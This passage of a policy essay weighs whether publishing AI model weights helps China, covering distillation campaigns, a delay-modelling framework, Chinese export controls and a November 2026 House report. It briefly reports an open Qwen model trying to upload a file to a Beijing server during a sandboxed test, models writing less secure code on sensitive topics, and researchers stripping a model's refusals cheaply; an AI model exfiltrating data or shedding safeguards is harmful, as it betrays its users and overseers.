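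The September counts cover March to July 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. Anthropic links Alibaba's campaign to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, not to Qwen3. These findings are therefore much stronger evidence about the Chinese models of 2026 than about the earlier ones that first led people to say China didn't need theft.

### The White House accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that engage in covert distillation on an industrial scale.

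Several researchers replied that there was no evidence for the US claim of IP theft, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's (Axios, 2026, *AI+ Government*).

Anthropic's September figures support part of the accusation, since they indicate that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers on a large scale in the months around K3's release. But the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Anthropic's Opus models, and Zhipu is the only company Anthropic names as having targeted Fable. The claim that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore better supported than the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable. Some of the exchanges may also have come too late to affect K3.

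People who call distillation theft argue that the firms allegedly used fake accounts and broke terms of service to obtain capabilities that a competitor had paid to develop. Others call it a normal technique, because developers everywhere train models on the outputs of other models, and doing so doesn't copy weights or code.

### Why secret weights do not stop distillation

Every campaign in Anthropic's reports targeted a closed model. Keeping Claude's weights secret did not prevent the campaigns, because the Chinese companies did not need the weights. They could get Claude's answers through the same hosted service as paying customers, or buy them from resellers.

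Limiting who can use a model seems to help. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It also says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, found the safeguards made the answers less useful, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. But one company can do only so much by itself, because a distiller can move to whichever good model has the weakest protection.

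Distillation weakens the claim that China "needs no theft", at least for people who count distillation as theft, but it doesn't justify limiting American open releases. If Meta or Amazon kept its next model closed, Alibaba could still collect answers from Claude. The evidence instead supports identity checks, limits on reselling access and better detection of fake accounts.

Publishing a frontier model's weights would make distillation easier, because nobody could ban the distillers. But if the published model were weaker than those already for sale, a distiller would gain little from it and would probably still prefer the stronger model's answers.

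### Close to the frontier, but not independent

DeepSeek's and Qwen's models support the claim that China can come close to the frontier without stealing weights. DeepSeek's published account explains how it could have built V3 with the chips and data it reported, and independent formulas give a similar training time. Anyone can also download V3 and check that it has the unusual design DeepSeek described. Stolen weights would be hard to disguise this way, because weights trained for one design don't work in another without extensive changes.

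DeepSeek's V3 depended on Nvidia's chips and American research, and the developers of later models seem to have relied on the outputs of American models too. This contradicts the stronger claim that Chinese developers need nothing from the United States.

DeepSeek and Qwen also don't show that China could take the lead. Chinese developers have mostly matched capabilities that American companies demonstrated first. Distillation helps most when the model being copied is stronger, so a Chinese company that overtook every American model would gain much less from it and would have to rely more on its own research. Some of that research is very good, and R1-Zero is a reason not to assume that Chinese companies can only follow.

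## How much delay withholding buys, calculated

People who think China would steal a closed model and people who think it would build its own agree that closing the weights only makes China wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a July preprint, turns this idea into a mathematical framework for calculating how long withholding delays each group and whether the delay is worthwhile. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so any numbers put into the formulas are illustrative. The formulas are still useful because they show how the two replies fit together.

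### The average wait

Commey assumes that if an American developer withholds a model, each actor, such as an intelligence agency or a small company, gets an adequate substitute at a random time. A yearly rate, λ (lambda), determines how soon this tends to happen. The rate never changes, so an actor that has searched for a year without success is no closer to getting a substitute than it was on the first day.

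The chance that the actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. At λ = 0.2, the actor has an 18 per cent chance of getting a substitute within a year and waits five years on average. At λ = 2, the chance is 86 per cent and the average wait is six months.

An actor may have several routes to a substitute and will use whichever works first. It is still waiting at time t only if every route has failed by then. If the routes are independent, the chance of that is e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × … = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂+…)t), so the combined rate is the sum of the individual rates.

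Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's yearly rate is 0.2 for theft, 0.5 for distillation and 0.6 for independent work. The total is 1.3, so the average wait is 1/1.3, or 0.77 years. If the developer could stop all theft, the total would fall to 1.1 and the average wait would rise to 0.91 years, which is less than two months longer.

If the rate for theft stays at 0.2 but all other routes combined have a rate of only 0.1, the average wait is 3.3 years, and stopping theft lengthens it to 10 years. The theft rate is the same as in the first example, but the chance that theft succeeds before any other route rises from 15 per cent to 67 per cent.

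The two replies therefore strengthen each other less than they seem to. Whether China can steal a model matters little if it can soon build an equivalent one. Better security is most valuable when China can't, because how long it waits may then depend on theft. The second example would best fit a very advanced model that the developer neither publishes nor sells, because rivals could not distil it.

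Stopping theft might add somewhat less delay than these figures suggest. In one part of the framework, actors choose how hard to look for a substitute, and Commey's equation implies that an actor with a lower starting rate tries harder. For example, an agency that could no longer steal weights might spend more on distillation.

### What a release adds at different times

If the developer publishes the weights, Commey's basic version treats every actor as having the model at once. Without publication, the actor would have had a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release therefore adds the difference, e^(−λt), multiplied by q, the usefulness of the model to that actor:

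capability added at time t = q × e^(−λt)

The table gives this as a percentage of q for three average waits. The first is close to the measured lags of Chinese models, and the other two come from the examples above.

| Average wait without release | Added at 3 months | Added at 1 year | Added at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (λ = 2) | 61% | 14% | under 1% |
| 0.77 years (λ = 1.3) | 72% | 27% | 2% |
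| 3.3 years (λ = 0.3) | 93% | 74% | 41% |

If China would take an average of six months to steal a withheld model, releasing it gives China a large advantage in the first few months and very little after a year or two. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right about the same release, because hackers who want to attack soon gain most of the model's value from it, while a military project that takes years gains almost none.

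### Who else has to wait

Closing the weights also delays those Commey calls defenders, groups that would use the model for protection, such as small utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

In Commey's first result, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders only if adversaries find substitutes faster. In the illustrative baseline they do, at a rate of 0.95 a year compared with 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate of 35 per cent a year, which makes permanent access from the first day worth 2.86 discounted years. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more.

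Commey describes how defenders had trouble with access after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but commercial APIs for frontier models refused its requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. We can't tell from one incident how often such refusals happen, and this team found a substitute quickly. As more good Chinese models appear, withholding an American one delays both attackers and defenders less.

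Defenders do not always wait longer. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the defenders' rate is 1.5 and the adversaries' is 0.2. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders after one year.

A difference in how useful the model is to each side can also reverse the result. Adversaries with a rate of 2 find substitutes much sooner than defenders with a rate of 0.5. But if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release still adds slightly more for adversaries after a year (0.68 compared with 0.61).

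Opportunistic attackers, the third group, have few skills or resources and almost no other way to get a comparable model. Their λ is close to zero, so a release gives them nearly the model's full value for as long as it is useful. A release that barely helps Chinese intelligence could still help many small-time criminals.

### When release is better overall

To compare policies, Commey combines these effects into one measure of welfare. In the simplest version, harm is proportional to capability. Let h be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model, and ρ (rho) the discount rate. Publishing gives these adversaries the model earlier, which adds a total discounted harm of h/(λ + ρ).

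Let G stand for everything else that release changes. It includes the gains to defenders and other users, minus misuse by opportunistic attackers and minus the cost of being unable to recall the weights. With some rearranging, Commey's condition for release to be the better policy becomes:

G > h/(λ + ρ)

The right-hand side shrinks as adversaries find substitutes faster, so there may be a threshold rate above which release is better and below which it is worse. If h is 1, ρ is 0.35 and G is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1.65 per year, or an average wait of about seven months. If G is 0.2 instead, the threshold rises to 4.65 per year, and release is better only if adversaries would wait less than about two and a half months on average.

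If G is negative, there is no threshold, because the right-hand side can approach zero but never fall below it. Withholding is then better even if China could get a substitute tomorrow. If G is greater than h/ρ (2.86 in this example), release is better even if China could never get the model any other way.

This is the main weakness of "they would get it anyway" as a complete argument for publishing. Even if it is true, it removes only one downside of release. Commey makes the same point about a state that already has an adequate substitute, as the PLA does for most ordinary American open-weight models.

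### Four policies compared

The full framework compares four policies and lets harm rise faster as attackers get further ahead of defenders. Commey tested it on 2,048 combinations of inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges, and counted how often each policy gave the highest welfare. The last column gives the baseline welfare scores, which are meaningful only as a ranking.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it wins | Baseline score |
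|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with safeguards that users can remove | 43.8% | −1.112 |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes | 32.1% | −1.067 |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights closed | 15.9% | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with few safeguards | 8.2% | −1.955 |

In the baseline, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, yet controlled access still beats minimally restricted release. The difference comes mostly from opportunistic misuse. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62 per cent of it and make legitimate work 13 per cent less effective. A Chinese agency would remove the safeguards, but many casual attackers would not.

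The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins in 6.25 per cent of combinations, and with wider ones it wins in 30.4 per cent. The share for minimally restricted release rises from 0.6 to 16.6 per cent. Someone could make either policy look good by choosing the ranges.

Commey sorted the combinations of inputs into quarters by how fast adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders. Controlled access won in 25.7 per cent of the slowest quarter and 11.4 per cent of the fastest. Sorting by opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference, with controlled access winning in 0.8 per cent of the lowest quarter and 38.4 per cent of the highest. Within the input ranges tested, the case for closing weights depends more on opportunistic attackers than on how fast a state could catch up, although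 the debate about China is mostly about the latter.

Distributed defence also matters. Safeguarded release won in 27.8 per cent of cases in the quarter where wider participation helped defence least, and in 59.0 per cent of cases in the quarter where it helped most.

### The value of a head start for defenders

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of this is:

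μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. If adversaries need an average of six months to find a substitute, a three-month window succeeds 38 per cent of the time and a six-month window 50 per cent. Even an unlimited window succeeds only 56 per cent of the time, because adversaries often find a substitute first. In Commey's example of a bad case, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, and a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

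*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about head starts. It treats each software flaw as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. Giving both sides the same better model speeds up both, but the attacker still has the shorter path. Giving it to the defender first creates a capability gap in the defender's favour, and this was the best policy for both the defender and the developer across the range of inputs tested.

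But Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer publishes. People who say China would get the model anyway reject that assumption. Landolt and colleagues also took their input figures from a panel of language models asked to act as experts, so those figures aren't measurements either. Commey's version is the better guide for China because it allows the attacker to gain access another way.

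### Testing the assumptions

Commey acknowledges that the framework leaves out events that affect several routes at once, and these could matter a lot for China. A chip shortage slows independent work and also makes distillation less useful, because the firm still has to train its own model on the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The two routes also need the same researchers. Interconnects points out that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and that learning to use them well is a research problem.

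If a chip shortage halved the rates for distillation and independent work in the first example, the total rate would fall from 1.3 to 0.75, and the average wait would rise from 0.77 to 1.33 years. Stopping theft would then lengthen the wait to 1.82 years, a gain of nearly six months, compared with less than two months without the shortage. Chip controls and better security therefore make each other more effective, which an estimate that treats them separately would miss.

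The constant rate is also unrealistic for independent work, which takes time to finish. Epoch AI's lags for Chinese models average seven months, and none is shorter than four. With the same average, Commey's formula would put about 44 per cent of waits under four months, so it probably understates what a release adds in the first few months. A constant rate may be a better approximation for theft by an agency with access to several labs.

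The calculation also assumes that an actor either has an adequate substitute or has nothing. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled, so whether it is an adequate substitute depends on the job. If a Chinese agency already has a model that is 80 per cent as useful as the withheld one, release can add at most the other 20 per cent. With a six-month average wait for a full substitute, the expected gain at three months is 12 per cent of the withheld model's usefulness, compared with 61 per cent if the agency had nothing.

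AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cheaper model can make many more attempts for the same money, which may make up for some of its weakness on tasks where repeated failures do no harm.

Publishing a model also doesn't mean everyone can use it immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips) for running Kimi K3, which a state laboratory could probably get much more easily than a small hospital. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between release and use, and found that publishing becomes less attractive when defenders take longer than adversaries to start using the model.

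This calculation is hard to use in practice mainly because its important inputs are unknown. No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so we can't calculate a theft rate, and the 0.2 in my example could be far too high or too low. Published lags don't give λ for any particular actor, because a company, an intelligence agency and a local police force have different routes. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how much harm a low-cost release would newly enable.

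The framework also covers only one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase. Each published model may add little to what China has but make the next substitute slightly easier to build.

### Two states in a race

Commey's framework is about attackers and defenders, so it fits hacking well but military competition poorly. The Pentagon can negotiate its own access to closed American models, so withholding the weights can delay the PLA without delaying the Pentagon. Commey's result about adversaries getting access before defenders therefore applies to small companies, maintainers and some allies, but not to the Pentagon.

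The framework also assumes that developers have already built their model. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic et al., 2026) instead studies openness while developers are still racing to build one, when publishing can change who wins. Commey leaves out this effect, which could make a release more harmful than the formula suggests. With a six-month average wait, the formula implies that a release adds almost nothing after three years. But if a Chinese laboratory used the published model to speed up its own research during those six months, its later models could also arrive sooner, and the gain would last well after China had a substitute for the original.

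## The same argument applied to Chinese releases

If publishing weights gives capabilities to a rival, China has been giving them to the United States since January 2025. American companies and universities can download Kimi or Qwen as freely as the PLA once downloaded Llama. Their experience shows what a rival gains in practice, and Beijing's response shows whether the Chinese government thinks it has lost anything.

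### How much Americans use Chinese models

The most detailed evidence about companies' use of Chinese models comes from a joint report that two House of Representatives committees published on November 20, 2026. The committees began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

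DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, which the public learned only when an independent developer identified the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of these models would not show up in sales figures.

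The committees picked these three companies as examples, so the examples don't show how common such use is. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In March, Luong counted at least 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, which also suggests wide use. But both figures cover the whole world, and downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model fifty times while testing it or download it once and serve millions of customers.

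*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured use in science more directly. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model in their research from those that only mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among those that relied on a single model family, Qwen's share reached 22 per cent in 2026, while Llama's fell from 12 per cent to 8.6 per cent in a year. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44 per cent.

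Much of Qwen's success in these papers came from Chinese scientists choosing Chinese models. The table gives Dunivin's adjusted estimates for single-family papers in 2026.

| Papers | Used a Chinese open-weight model | Used another open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| With no observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Scientists without a link to China still used non-Chinese open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. Not all of these scientists are American, but American science probably relies on Qwen much less than the overall figure suggests.

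### What American users gained

Anysphere closely resembles the company that worried NTIA in 2024, but with the countries reversed. It took a foreign rival's base model, avoided the cost of training one, and could spend its money on the product instead. Airbnb got a capable model that it can adapt and run on servers of its choice.

OpenAI and Anthropic gained much less, because they already had better models than the ones Moonshot and Zhipu published. The Pentagon probably gained little too, since it can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems. Chinese releases have mostly made AI cheaper and easier to adapt for American businesses, without giving the United States a capability it lacked.

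### Why Beijing allowed the releases

The Chinese government could have stopped these companies from publishing, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He also lists the benefits to China. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and undercut the high prices of American developers. They also suit a start-up that may not have enough chips to serve many customers while training its next model, because others can run the published model on their own hardware.

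Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that published models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. They also think Beijing is taking advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools for regulating published weights.

One argument for Beijing to control releases is that a model that can break into American networks can also break into Chinese ones. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the *South China Morning Post* that China may decide, as the United States did with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026). Webster thinks this could happen, but doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance, and the best models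 need very expensive hardware.

Officials may also worry about losing technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who argue that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, and so must keep core technologies from leaving the country. Americans made much the same argument about Llama.

### Xi's speech and the draft export controls

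Since June 2026, China's Commerce Ministry has held closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials also discussed barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

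Reuters revealed the talks in early July. On July 17, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some listeners concluded that he had decided in favour of open weights. Webster points out that the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about risk and "controllability". Xi also called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems.

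On October 16, the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, website or app, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

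The draft reportedly covers large models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, have more than 2 trillion weights, or rank in the global top ten. Stan (2026) reported these criteria in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. DeepSeek's V3 is well below the first two limits. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the first limit, and its number of weights is a third of the second. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the second limit, although the draft can't apply to copies that are already public.

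The draft would let Beijing restrict the release of China's largest and best models, but the strictness of the restriction would depend on how often officials refuse a licence. Within a week, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests the ministry does not intend to end open releases. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, nevertheless expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable.

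### Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed

On November 16, one day after the public comment period on the draft ended, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, without publishing the weights. It had a commercial reason to withhold them, since it charges for access to the model, and closed weights were its normal practice for the Max series. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first Max model whose weights it published, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that Beijing influenced the decision. Alibaba still plans to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

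Foreign users did not lose much when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) cites a test of command-line work on which Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days earlier. As long as one strong Chinese developer keeps publishing its weights, another can close its models without depriving Americans of much.

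### From transfer to dependence

In early 2025, American politicians were still mostly worried about what China was taking from the United States. That April, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China and of training on data "unlawfully obtained" from American companies. The committee recommended new restrictions on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025).

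By June 2026, CNAS (2026) was treating the worldwide spread of Chinese models as a separate danger that could give the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter telephone markets in poorer countries. The supplier gives away the first part of a system, and the customer later finds the rest hard to do without.

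The transfer argument holds that a country that publishes weights strengthens its rival, while the dependence argument holds that the country gains power over its rival. Both can be true of the same release, because users may benefit now and be harmed by their dependence later. But someone who believes that American releases strengthen China and that Chinese releases weaken America needs to explain why China benefits in both cases.

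The best explanation is that a country comes to depend on foreign models only when it has no good substitute at home. Chinese companies built on Llama in 2023 and the PLA experimented with it in 2024, but both moved to Chinese models once those were good enough, so Llama gave the United States very little lasting leverage over them. American companies have no comparable alternative, since the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the House committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

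The two worries also support opposite policies, since fear of transfer is a reason for American developers to publish less and fear of dependence is a reason to publish more. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, accepts that a country can make others dependent on its technology and wants the United States to be the country that does so.

### The House report of November 2026

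The committees reached five main findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.
4. Beijing uses open release deliberately to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away.
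5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable.

The company records support the first two findings well. For the fourth finding, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner cite an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These passages show that some people in the Chinese system want to create dependence, but not that Moonshot or Alibaba publishes weights for that reason. The commercial reasons Webster gives would explain the companies' behaviour just as well.

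The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's evidence fits this comparison poorly. The company told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

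China also can't turn off a downloaded copy. It does have leverage over later versions, because it can withhold their weights or change their licences. The committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb could keep using its current models until they became outdated, then pay more for an American model. That would be a nuisance for Airbnb and might be a serious expense for a smaller company, but it would not interrupt anyone's service overnight.

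The committees are more convincing when they say that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast. Cursor's customers could not see that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, which would have mattered if the base model had contained a hidden flaw. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. In October, the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, Qwen's developer, and one test does not prove that anyone planned the upload. But running a model on American servers keeps data from China only if the model can't send it there.

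Misuse is a separate problem from dependence, because criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not any American company uses it. According to the committees, someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. They also report that researchers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

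### What critics answer

American technology companies had disputed the third finding in their July open letter, which OpenAI signed a few days after the others. According to CEPA, the letter rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material. The signatories wanted the law to target unlawful copying rather than distillation in general. Two months later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models, so signing the letter did not mean approving of what Chinese companies do.

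The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* disputes that restricting access makes the United States safer. The Commerce Department took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June. They were unavailable for 18 days, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. R Street argues that such measures push users towards Chinese models, because nobody wants to build on something Washington can turn off. This is plausible, though the paper gives no figures for how many users switched. R Street also notes that two security firms used older open models to get results comparable to those of Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. However, the firms were searching software in which Anthropic had already found flaws, which is easier than being the first to find them.

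Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing these claims, but the one about costs follows from the committees' second finding.

The committees and their American critics agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. R Street wants a competitive American open ecosystem, and the committees recommend building an American open-weight model, so neither could consistently argue that every American release gives China an advantage.

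### Which American releases would still help China

Both American and Chinese releases have mainly helped users who didn't already have a model as good. Kimi saved Anysphere a training run, but Anthropic had no reason to replace Claude with it. By the same reasoning, an American release weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, such as Amazon's Ergo, helps China very little. Beijing's draft follows a similar logic, since it restricts only models near the top in capability.

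American experience with Chinese models is a poor guide to what would happen if an American developer published its best model. Chinese companies have released models that were months behind the best American ones, so no American laboratory has received weights far better than its own. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, Moonshot, Zhipu and the PLA would all get a model far better than their own.

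This would not change very much if Beijing closed its best models. The draft limits exports, so Chinese companies and the PLA could keep using those models at home, and a weaker American release would still add little for them. It would help Airbnb, a bank in Seoul or a university in Brazil much more, because they would have lost their supply of new Chinese weights.

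## The charge that the argument protects closed AI companies

Many of the people who warn about open-weight models and China work for companies that sell closed models. Their critics say that these companies want to get rid of a cheap competitor and use national security as an excuse. The charge combines three claims:

1. Companies that sell closed models would profit from limits on open weights.
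2. They have asked the government for such limits.
3. Their security argument is therefore false, or they do not believe it themselves.

Critics usually offer evidence for the first two claims and infer the third from them. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the third claim needs its own evidence.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that parts of the Trump administration had tried several times to discourage or block the use of Chinese open models in the United States. Officials who opposed heavy regulation had stopped every attempt. Some of them had since left, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of a ban a new chance to push for one.

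Axios also quoted David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI from outside the government. Sacks had written on X the day before that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called these labs a duopoly in AI model revenue. He had viewed the market more favorably in August 2025, when he wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

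On July 23, reporters repeatedly asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban on Chinese models. He said that OpenAI believes in access and that having more models is good, but did not directly oppose a ban (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The next day, nearly 200 startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

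Also on July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, create competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they wrote that defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked for computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter does not mention China, although talk of a ban on Chinese models had prompted it.

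The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but none of the three leading closed-model developers. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by July 27, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Amazon. Anthropic is not on that list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate reply on July 27.

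After the outcry, the administration dropped the idea of a ban for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had worried that the two companies, both planning to go public, would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

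### Amodei's reply

Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither of his two main fears.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. For these purposes it doesn't matter whether the weights are public, still less whether American businesses use the model. He suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to the PLA for its drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance. A ban on open weights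 would not affect such a model.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights from any country may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But a ban on business use would miss the people he is worried about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and said that this had never been his goal.

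Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argues that China cannot overtake American developers without American chips.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks can bring China to within a few months of the frontier but not past it.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. To be effective, the testing would have to be worldwide. He thinks China might cooperate to some extent, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

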